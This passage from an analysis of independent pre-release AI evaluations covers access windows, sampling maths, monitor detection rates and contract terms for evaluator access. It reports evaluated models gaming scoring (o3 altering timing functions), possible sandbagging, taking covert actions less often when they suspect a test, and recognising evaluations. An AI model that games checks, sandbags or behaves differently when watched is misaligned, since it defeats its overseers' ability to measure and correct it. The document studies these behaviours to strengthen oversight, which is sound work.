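An evaluator can look for rare answers in short conversations within almost any access window. Looking for rare actions in long autonomous tasks is much harder. At this rate limit, looking for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour takes ten full days, even if every run works.

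The same formula shows what past evaluations could have caught. METR's 789 monitored runs of GPT-5 gave it a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in about 1 run in 260, if the monitor missed nothing. Apollo Research collected more than 4,600 samples from GPT-5, enough for the same chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in about 1 sample in 1,500. But it spread them over more than 180 test environments, or about 25 in each. A behaviour that appeared in only one of those environments would have to occur in about 1 sample in 9 there for Apollo to have the same chance of seeing it.

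An imperfect monitor further increases the number of runs needed. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor that caught 79% of the artificial examples of sandbagging in one of its datasets. At that detection rate, catching a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs takes about 3,800 runs instead of 3,000.

### What fits into 5, 10 and 20 business days

Few evaluators publish how long each stage takes, so any schedule has to mix published figures with assumptions. This one is for a single team with tests ready to run.

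| Stage | Business days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up accounts and fitting the scaffold | 2 | Assumed |
| First run of existing tests | 3 | UK AISI's "few days" for automated tests |
| Reading transcripts | 2 | Assumed |
| Elicitation and re-running | 5–10 | UK AISI's one to two weeks for tests with manual work |
| Draft report | 2 | METR's time from the bug warning to its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
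| Developer's review and corrections | 3 | METR's time from that draft to publication |
| **Total** | **17–22** | |

The total may be a little high, since UK AISI's figure for manual work already includes some reading of transcripts. It could also be low, because METR's quick draft and review were for a modest update to a model it already knew. METR's 20 business days with GPT-5 fall inside the range, which gives the estimate some mild support.

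With 5 days, the evaluator can set up and complete the first run, then give the developer raw scores and whatever an automated monitor has flagged. It has no time to read the transcripts properly, improve the elicitation or write a report. These results can still show whether a model needs a closer look, which is how UK AISI uses quick automated tests. A high score in a dangerous area is a warning even without better elicitation. A low score is much less informative, because the evaluator can't tell whether it came from a weak model or a badly fitted scaffold.

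With 10 days, the evaluator can also read the transcripts, spend a day fixing obvious faults and give the developer a two-day draft before launch. It still has to skip nearly all of the elicitation loop, and the developer's review has to wait until after release. Charnock and colleagues similarly found that evaluators with up to three weeks usually lack time to adapt their methods, build scaffolds for the particular model or re-run failed tests. METR, however, managed to re-run its tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within two weeks.

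A 20-day window has room for every stage, including eight days for elicitation, but not for new tests or the most intensive studies. UK AISI allows several weeks for full testing by outside experts, which can include experiments that compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. Questions about how a developer uses its own models take even longer to answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a METR analysis of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks.

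### What can replace days

A developer that can't offer 20 days may offer something else. How much this helps depends on which step is delaying the evaluator.

More staff would speed up reading, since ten people can read ten transcripts at once, but would help less with elicitation, where each round depends on the one before. An evaluator also can't count on adding people for one short window, because they are hard to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

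Computing power and higher rate limits help most with sampling. Raising the assumed limit tenfold would cut the time needed for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour from ten days to one. This uses the developer's money and computing capacity but does not delay the launch, so it may be the easiest concession to get. Low limits can also distort results. METR warns that a model may stall while it waits for its turn, and whatever it was working on may expire in the meantime, which looks like a failure of ability. OpenAI limited the rate at which Apollo Research could view GPT-5's reasoning. Raising the rate limit does not shorten a single long run, though. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model has 24 hours to work on a problem, and up to 100 hours in some experiments. An evaluator that used the longer setting would wait more than four days for its first result.

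AI already does much of the reading. METR's cheating monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating from other models, and it cut the number of runs people had to read from 385 to 27. But nearly half of those 27 were false alarms, as were all seven runs that a monitor flagged for sandbagging, so people still had to check the flagged runs. METR also used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check a closely related model from the same company. The two might share blind spots, so a cautious evaluator would also read a random sample of unflagged runs.

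Output probabilities can replace some repeated sampling when the evaluator wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular short answer. They are less useful for long tasks, where a model can reach the same harmful result by a huge number of routes. If the evaluator has never thought of a behaviour, it also won't know which outputs to look up.

The most promising substitute is an earlier checkpoint. An evaluator can use one to set up accounts, fit its scaffold and do most of its elicitation before the final version exists. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, though it regards how similar they must be to the final model as an open scientific question. METR used an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to look for faulty tasks, and also ran it on two long projects that people had to grade by hand.

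Even if everything else is finished when the final checkpoint arrives, the evaluator still needs time to work on it. In the schedule above, that work takes 10 business days: three to run the tests, two to read the results, two for the draft and three for the review. If a developer offers 20 days but replaces the model on day 15, the evaluator has only five days left, half of what this work requires.

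## What evaluators could not establish in short windows

When time runs out, evaluators usually publish what they have, with a few sentences on how far to trust it. METR, for example, called its evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of o3 and o4-mini "preliminary". These caveats are the best public evidence of how short windows limit evaluations. But evaluators also attribute these limits to wrong checkpoints, missing information and evaluation awareness, and a longer window would solve only some of these problems.

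### Scores that were still rising

METR's work on o1-preview in 2024, described in the system card for the o1 models (OpenAI, 2024), is the clearest case of an evaluator needing more time. METR had eight days with an early version and then six with o1-preview. On METR's tasks, o1-preview did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. But METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the models, meaning it could not name a level of ability that they were certain not to exceed.

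METR's doubt came from the testing itself. In its basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and scored below public models. METR then adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the software chose among several options at each step. These changes brought o1-preview level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the new scaffold was not simply better for all models. When access ended, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, and METR thought only a small share of them reflected real limits of the model.

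This is fairly direct evidence that time matters, because the same team got a different result on the same tasks after a little more work. However, some of the gain may have come from the extra computation used to choose among options. The improved score only matched a model already on the market, so the extra work did not uncover a new danger.

A longer window would help with this problem if the evaluator used it. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, and warned that a better scaffold might produce much better performance. Those models were already public, so no launch date forced METR to stop. The case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less clear, because METR did most of its work in a single week, as miclchen notes, but published its report more than a month after launch. METR's own schedule may have limited that work as much as Anthropic's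 did. A minimum access window guarantees calendar days, but the evaluator still needs enough staff to test during them.

### Results for a version nobody released

METR had seven days to evaluate an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A second week would have improved its measurement of that checkpoint, but OpenAI released a different version. METR's published results for o3 and o4-mini also came from earlier checkpoints.

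A late checkpoint can differ greatly from the final model. OpenAI ran its own hacking tests on two versions of o1-preview, using exercises in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. With 12 attempts at each exercise, the near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level exercises and the final version solved 43.0%. At professional level the rate rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and neither version solved any at college level. The difference did not change OpenAI's decision to rate the cyber risk low, but it could have mattered for a model closer to a danger threshold.

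The final model scored about the same as a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training. In this case, at least, testing that version would have predicted the final model's hacking ability better than testing the near-final checkpoint did.

A short check on the final model might show whether findings from an earlier checkpoint still hold, but more days with the earlier checkpoint would not. UK AISI did its main tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on an early snapshot. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

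### Questions that more testing would not have answered

OpenAI (2025) reported that METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model had to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. A model that games its tests might also sandbag, or hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

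METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It added that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. Apollo Research tested the same two models and found it "unlikely" that either would cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

METR's GPT-5 evaluation suggests that more days would not have settled the question of sandbagging. By METR's count, it took three weeks, like the o3 evaluation, but this time METR could read the model's reasoning and had OpenAI's checklist answers. With these, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The comparison is not controlled, because the models differed and METR's methods had improved between evaluations.

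METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives further examples. Anthropic had written a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it. METR sent the company more than two dozen questions about the report, and the answers led it to drop or soften several objections. Anthropic also disclosed a problem that METR could not have found by testing the model itself. One of the company's experiments, on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

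Sometimes the evaluator lacks a test that is hard enough. Even the larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026 was already "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Evaluators would learn little about the upper limit of a model's abilities by running those tasks for another month if the model already solves most of them.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

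Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo was concerned that evaluation awareness might account for them.

Four months later, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the same concern. It had received its first checkpoint 12 days before launch. In a system card statement co-written with Apollo, Anthropic reports that preliminary tests revealed no egregious misalignment, but that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo judged that learning much more about the model's alignment would require substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

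Evaluation awareness had made Apollo's existing tests uninformative, and Apollo did not expect to develop better ones quickly. A few more days of testing would probably have produced more results that were equally doubtful.

The formula from the previous section shows when extra runs can help. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it takes a situation to be real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of catching it is about

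n ≈ 3 / (p × (1 − a))

To detect a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs if the model never recognises a test, 6,000 if it recognises half the tests and 30,000 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough, and the evaluator needs a different kind of experiment.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Apollo ran on o3 with OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages from o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, the unedited test had understated the behaviour by almost half.

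An evaluator with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning, however long the window lasts. Anthropic went further with Opus 4.6 and suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. According to Apollo Research, some forms of misaligned behaviour then became more common. Evaluators may therefore need both time and deeper access to overcome evaluation awareness.

UK AISI did report results for Opus 4.6 after three working days, on the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when a developer used it internally. Anthropic published the institute's findings and its account of their limits. UK AISI found no sabotage. The model mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

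But Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. A low rate of comments about testing therefore doesn't show that a model failed to recognise the test. It is less clear why Apollo saw frequent comments and UK AISI saw few, though the differences between their tests may account for it.

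UK AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident of not getting caught. AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm. With more time, AISI could have added scenarios and runs, but a model that waits for a real opportunity could still have passed.

### What weeks of public use added

The best evidence of how much extra time helps evaluators would come from one team that tested a model briefly before release, continued testing the same version for several weeks afterwards, and published both results. None of the published accounts of these evaluations includes such a comparison. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after the limited release, but this was a new test, not a continuation of an earlier one.

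In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, which is evidence no evaluator can have before launch.

METR, however, was reviewing Anthropic's case rather than repeating a short evaluation with more time, so its review cannot show what extra testing days would have revealed. A clean public record is also limited evidence, because although users would notice a spectacular failure, successful sabotage might go unnoticed for much longer than a few weeks.

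METR's two main objections concerned the quality of the evidence. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. It also found very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, since Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of only 16 staff. None of them believed the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

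Anthropic's own testers were also short of time. The company disclosed that, "under time pressure", they had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 but acknowledged that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. External evaluators who rely on a developer's internal results inherit any resulting mistakes, even if their own access window is long.

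### How METR reached a conclusion in two weeks

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best evidence that some models can be evaluated in less than four weeks. In about two weeks, METR concluded that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold and a low risk of "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources it needs to operate independently of humans and avoids shutdown. METR had earlier work to build on, and its argument had four steps.

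1. METR's GPT-5 evaluation had already found that further incremental development was unlikely to create either danger. Incremental meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or in the tools and permissions it had.
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked like such an improvement. Its 50% time horizon was only about 25 minutes longer than that of GPT-5. Like GPT-5, it failed every attempt at two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.
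3. METR then projected the trend six months ahead. It assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally for 60 days before release, and took a figure near the top of the range of plausible trends. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a more cautious ceiling.
4. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. Models had generally done worse in messy real work than in benchmarks, and a tenfold speed-up would require them to do nearly all the engineering with very little human checking.

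This is a reasonable way to save time, and it supports shorter windows for small updates. But METR could make the argument in two weeks only because it had already spent three weeks on GPT-5. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified checklist answers.

The conclusion was also narrower than the one for GPT-5. METR did not assess the new model's alignment, its usefulness for chemical or biological weapons, or its ability to persuade people. It mostly did not address whether the model might sabotage its developer, which it had covered for GPT-5, and said a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the company. METR looked at 81 runs with visible reasoning, about a tenth of the number it had monitored for GPT-5. It also could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, such as one from an algorithmic breakthrough.

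An evaluator also cannot repeat this argument indefinitely, because several small improvements add up to a large one. Each new model needs a comparison with the last one that had a full evaluation, not just with its immediate predecessor. Measurements can also become too uncertain for the comparison to work. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were too far apart to show whether the model was above or below the 20-hour ceiling.

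### What one week can and cannot support

Short windows most limit evaluators' ability to show that a model can't do something. One confirmed success is enough to show that it can, but to show that it can't, evaluators must have tried hard enough that a success would probably have appeared. Charnock and colleagues likewise expect evaluators with one to three weeks to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of a model's abilities, but often no more. They add that longer access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a worrying test and interpret the result in context.

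The table applies this to an evaluation with one week of access and tests ready to run.

| Claim in the report | Can one week support it? | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| The model did something dangerous or deceptive | Yes | Whether a person read the run and ruled out a faulty test |
| The model can do at least this much | Yes | Whether the evaluator removed runs in which the model cheated |
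| The model is a small step beyond an earlier one | Sometimes | Whether the earlier model had a longer evaluation, and what the developer has changed since |
| The released safeguards resist known attacks | Only for the attacks tried | Whether the evaluator had the final configuration |
| The model cannot do this | Only if it is far from succeeding | Whether scores were still rising when access ended |
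| The model rarely misbehaves | Only for short tasks | How many runs there were, and how often the model recognised the test |
| The model would not deceive or sabotage | No | Which scenarios the evaluator tried, and whether it could inspect or edit the model's reasoning |

Four weeks of access would make it much easier to support a claim that a model cannot do something, and would help evaluators study rare behaviour in longer tasks. It would not be enough to establish that a model would never deceive or sabotage, because a model that recognises its tests can behave well for four weeks too.

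The phrase "no evidence of" needs the most careful reading. Apollo and UK AISI both found no serious misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, but UK AISI presented this as a limited finding about particular scenarios, while Apollo asked readers to give its result no weight. Someone who saw only the headline results would not know about this difference.

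## What a guarantee has to specify

If a guarantee promises only "20 business days", the developer and the evaluator can still disagree about when the count begins, which version of the model has to be available, and what happens if the model launches before the window ends. Existing contracts would show how others have settled these points, but their terms are rarely public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, therefore had to judge access and independence from outward signs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on evaluation protocols, the scope of an assessment, or how to disclose results and act on them. This leaves the drafter to work mainly from two published texts, AEF-1 and the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

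### AEF-1 and the three access levels

AEF-1, by Stosz and colleagues (2025), lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The founding members of the forum behind it include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the EU, has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

The standard's main condition is that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever they are testing. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, the developer should also share, where relevant, the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), information about training, its own test results and any vulnerabilities it knows of. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too. AEF-1 says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days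 for substantially novel systems.

"Sufficient", "relevant" and "often" suit a standard like AEF-1, which has to cover many kinds of evaluation, but they are too vague for a contract. A developer could give an evaluator five days without contradicting a statement about what is often necessary. AEF-1 is useful as a checklist of what to ask for and as evidence that 20 days is a reasonable request, but the contract itself needs to state the minimum number of days.

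Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and time as three separate things to negotiate. They then combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the previous level.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box use of the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; visible reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Full access to the model's internals and to the filters |
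| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief assurances about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |
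| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels set a duration, but not a very usable one. AL1 and AL2 have the same 20-day minimum, although the accompanying text describes AL1 as giving evaluators "minimal time" and AL2 as giving them longer windows. AL3 specifies only "more than 20" days. If a contract promised only "AL1 access", the evaluator could cite the 20 days and the developer could cite the words "minimal time".

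A drafter can avoid this by using the levels for depth and information and stating the number of days separately. Charnock and colleagues allow this, since they say companies need not offer the same level on every dimension. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. AL3 is a much more ambitious request, since they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

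### When the count starts and stops

The access window could start when the parties sign, when the developer announces that a model is coming, when the evaluator first logs in, when the evaluator has everything it was promised, or when the final checkpoint arrives. The signing and the announcement are poor choices because the evaluator can't test anything yet. The first login is easy to prove, but the evaluator may have only one working account at that point.

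METR first got access to GPT-5 for its evaluation on July 10, 2025, and had preliminary findings on August 1, six days before the model's release on August 7. Its access window was 22 days if the guarantee counts to preliminary findings, or 28 days if it counts to release.

| Counting rule | Business days | Meets a floor of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| First access to preliminary findings | 17 | No |
| First access to the day before release | 20 | Yes |
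| The same, leaving out the day of first access | 19 | No |
| Arrival of the final checkpoint to the day before release | Unknown, at most 20 | Unknown |

Legal documents often don't count the day of the event that starts a period. If a contract guarantees 20 days of access without specifying whether that day counts, even the best precedent for 20 days could be a breach.

The last row is unknown because the date GPT-5's final checkpoint arrived is not public. The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are clearer. Counting to the day before METR published its report, there were 11 weekdays from METR's first access, eight from the arrival of the checkpoint that turned out to be final, six from the day OpenAI confirmed that it was final, and five from OpenAI's warning that a bug might have affected it.

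The access window should probably start on the day the evaluator can use everything on an agreed list, such as the model, its variants, the documents and the promised rate limit. This gives the developer a reason to prepare everything early. However, the evaluator could delay the start by complaining about a small omission, so the list should be closed and the evaluator should have to report anything missing within a day.

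The count should end on the day before release, and the contract should define "release". OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations. If "release" meant general availability, a developer could give the model to selected customers during the window. The contract should also specify whether the developer's time to review the findings counts towards the 20 days.

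Both sides also need to know what happens when the time runs out. In the United States, a 2026 executive order allows the government "up to thirty days" with a model. A critique in Tech Policy Press, an online policy magazine, points out that the order doesn't define when the period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires. The critique recommends that the developer be allowed to release the model by default once the period ends. The same default makes sense for a private guarantee of minimum access, because it gives the developer a date to plan around, and an evaluator that has not finished can say so in its report.

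Business days are a better unit than calendar days for a small team that doesn't work weekends, but the contract has to say whose holidays count. Because of public holidays, a four-week window that opened on Monday, December 14, 2026 would contain 17 business days in England and 18 in the United States. Even a day on which both sides are working may not be a business day. OpenAI told METR which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final on November 11, 2025, a US federal holiday.

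### Which checkpoint counts, and what restarts the clock

A guarantee can require 20 business days of access in total, with at least 10 on the release candidate, the version the developer intends to ship. The earlier schedule allowed ten days for work on the final checkpoint. Counting only days with the final checkpoint would give the evaluator the most relevant results, but the developer would have to leave a finished model unused for four weeks, and any setup and elicitation done on an earlier version would not count. If days with any checkpoint counted, the developer could supply an old one.

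The guarantee also has to name each evaluator. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that o3's outside evaluators had received both early checkpoints and launch candidates. That statement can be true of the group even if one evaluator, like METR, published results only for early checkpoints.

A guarantee also has to specify what happens if the model changes after the ten days have begun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on proposed licensed bodies that would check AI systems, argues that a finding should apply only to the system and conditions the evaluator examined. A change of tools can matter as much as a change to the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated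 cyberattacks when its scaffold used compaction, a way of keeping the relevant information as a long task goes on. If a developer added compaction the day before launch, it would release a more capable system than the evaluator had tested, even if the model stayed the same.

Restarting the whole window after every change would be excessive. It could even make a model less safe, because a developer that found a weakness on day 18 would have a reason to leave it alone. A graded rule avoids most of this:

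| Change during the window | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Further training, or a different checkpoint | 10 new business days with the new version |
| New tools or a new scaffold | 5 new business days for the affected tests |
| New safeguards around the same model | 5 new business days for safeguard tests |
| Changes to price or appearance | Nothing |

The five days allow three for running tests and two for reading the results. They would have helped with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's playbook, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. But UK AISI could not properly test the safeguards in the final configuration.

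The parties could instead run an agreed set of automated tests on the old and new versions, and restart the access window only if the scores differ by more than they normally do between runs of the same version. This takes less work, but it works only for abilities that the tests measure well. For example, if a model already solves nearly every task, its score will stay almost the same after it improves.

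### What the evaluator gets during the window

A guarantee should list exactly what evaluators must receive before the access window begins. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. In its playbook, OpenAI also gives guidance on getting the best performance from a model and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, but the playbook sets no minimum period of access.

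A guarantee should include access to the model's reasoning. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, it told the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo needed the reasoning to see that the model might have suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of this suspicion in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the control condition.

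A drafter can specify depth of access by listing each item or by asking for parity with the developer's staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft EU rules for official evaluations, notes that the draft covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. With parity, the evaluator doesn't need to foresee every tool it might want. A developer is unlikely to grant a private evaluator full parity, but it might agree to parity for output probabilities and fine-tuning.

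A guarantee should state rate limits as numbers, because the computing budget can change the result. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator that wants 100 runs at the higher budget needs 10 billion tokens. Running around the clock, the evaluator would need about seven days at 1 million tokens per minute, but 69 days at 100,000, which is about two and a half times the 28 calendar days in a window of 20 business days. A contract should therefore set both a total budget and a minimum rate.

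Evaluators also need someone inside the company to answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, as auditors have in other industries. A three-day wait for answers, like METR's with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is tolerable in a 20-day window but would use up most of a five-day one. A contract could require answers within two business days and extend the window by a day for each day they are late. It should extend the window in the same way when the service is down. If evaluators' accounts switch off automatically on an agreed date, someone has to move that date whenever the window is extended.

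Continued access to the tested version after release would be easy to add to a guarantee. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model even after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. This wouldn't delay a launch, and it would let a team compare its findings from a short window with later ones.

### Minor updates, new capabilities and emergencies

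Few developers would accept four weeks of testing for every small update, and METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that small updates don't need that long. For a minor update, 10 business days with the release candidate may be enough. A large jump in capability may need more than 20, particularly if the evaluator has to develop new tests.

The harder problem is who decides whether a model is a minor update, since developers have an obvious interest in calling it one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of outside safeguard testing that begins "If we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing". The promise also depends on high-quality testing being available. Because the developer decides whether both conditions hold, the promise obliges it to do very little. The paper gave the developer's framework 25%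 for having third parties replicate its evaluations.

An evaluator can avoid this by making the long window the default and allowing the short one only if the evaluator agrees in writing. Each new model should be compared with the last one that had a full evaluation, so that small updates can't add up unnoticed. The contract could also rule out the short window automatically if the developer has changed the model's architecture, given it important new permissions, or found that it crosses a higher danger threshold in the developer's own framework. The evaluator can only choose between 10 and 20 days, so this doesn't give it a veto, though a developer may object that it does.

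Emergencies are harder to handle. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the current model, and its replacement fixes the flaw, waiting 20 days could do more harm than good. A contract with no emergency exception would probably not survive the first such case. But if the developer alone could decide what counts as an emergency, it might claim one before every launch.

A usable exception would apply only when releasing the model would reduce a serious harm, and competition from other companies would not qualify. A named executive should have to give the reasons in writing, as the Tech Policy Press critique recommends for government decisions about a release. The developer should release the model only to the users who need it, give the evaluator its remaining testing days afterwards, and commit to withdrawing the model if the findings are bad enough.

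### The right to publish

METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the formal power to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information that is now public.

METR thought it was reasonable to have a confidentiality review, but it warned readers that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". It based part of its assessment of the model's behaviour on internal incidents that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator with more inside information can reach better conclusions, but under terms like these the developer also has the right to block more of those conclusions.

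The contract can give the developer one of roughly three rights: a right of approval, as OpenAI had; a right to make comments, which the evaluator may ignore; or a right to remove specified kinds of confidential information by a deadline. A right of approval puts the evaluator in the weakest position, and a right to comment may lead the developer to share less. The right to remove specified information, which resembles SecureBio's terms, is probably the best compromise. The contract should say that conclusions about risk are never confidential in themselves, that the evaluator may reveal that it removed something, and that the developer consents if it hasn't responded by the deadline.

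Some facts should be publishable whatever else is confidential: the dates of access, the number of business days, the checkpoints tested, the rate limits, any requests the developer refused, and the evaluator's opinion on whether it had enough time. None of this would help a competitor much, except perhaps the access dates if they were published before launch, so those can wait until the model is out. The developer should also agree to state the length of the window if it cites the evaluation in its system card.

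METR's tests of GPT-5.4 initially gave a time horizon of about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR removed the cheating. Either figure could have served someone's interests, so neither the developer nor the evaluator should publish a number until the review is complete.

Finally, a right to publish is worth little if an evaluator that uses it loses access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes present evaluators as dependent on company goodwill, and argues that their access and finances should be secure regardless of what they find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals for safe-harbour agreements, which would protect evaluators acting in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. A contract for one model can include these protections but can't easily guarantee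 an invitation to the next evaluation, so a contract that covers every major model over two or three years is much stronger than a series of separate ones.

### What happens after a breach

The usual remedy for a broken contract, money for the loss, fits this case badly. If a developer releases a model after four days of evaluator access instead of 20, the evaluator loses very little money, and METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its work. Most of the possible harm falls on people who are not parties to the contract. A court could in principle order the developer to delay the launch, but the evaluator would have only days to get the order and would be suing a company its future work depends on.

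Remedies that take effect without a lawsuit are more realistic. The simplest is to postpone the earliest release date automatically by one day for every day of missing access. If the developer releases the model anyway, the agreement could require it to state the shortfall in the system card, provide the missing days afterwards, and pay a fixed sum to a research fund that neither side controls. The evaluator would also be free to publish its account immediately. A large company could easily afford the payment, so most of the pressure would come from having to admit the breach in the same document as its safety claims.

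### How a developer can keep the promise and defeat it

A developer can give an evaluator 20 business days and still leave it very little time for useful testing. A late checkpoint or a busy legal department can cause this without any bad faith.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Wording that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tests an unfinished checkpoint | The developer won't say whether the version is final, or replaces it near the end | At least 10 of the 20 days must be with the release candidate, and replacing it restarts the 10 |
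| The developer throttles access | Runs wait in a queue, or the evaluator finishes far fewer than it planned | A minimum rate and total budget, with an extra day for each day below the rate |
| Paperwork arrives late | The clock is running while lawyers discuss confidentiality or questions go unanswered | The clock starts only when the evaluator can use everything on the agreed list |
| The floor becomes the normal maximum | Every window ends on day 20, and the developer answers requests for more time by citing the contract | The evaluator may ask for more time with reasons, and the developer must answer in writing |

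The last problem is the hardest to prevent by contract, because a developer that has promised 20 days has no duty to give 21. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Requiring the developer to answer requests for more time in writing doesn't produce more time, but it creates a record of refusals that the evaluator can publish. The contract should also say that completing the 20 days is not evidence that they were enough, so that a developer can't cite its compliance as proof of a thorough evaluation.

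### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration for discussion and doesn't come from any existing contract. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the applicable law. Schedule A would list the model versions, documents, rate limits and computing budget.

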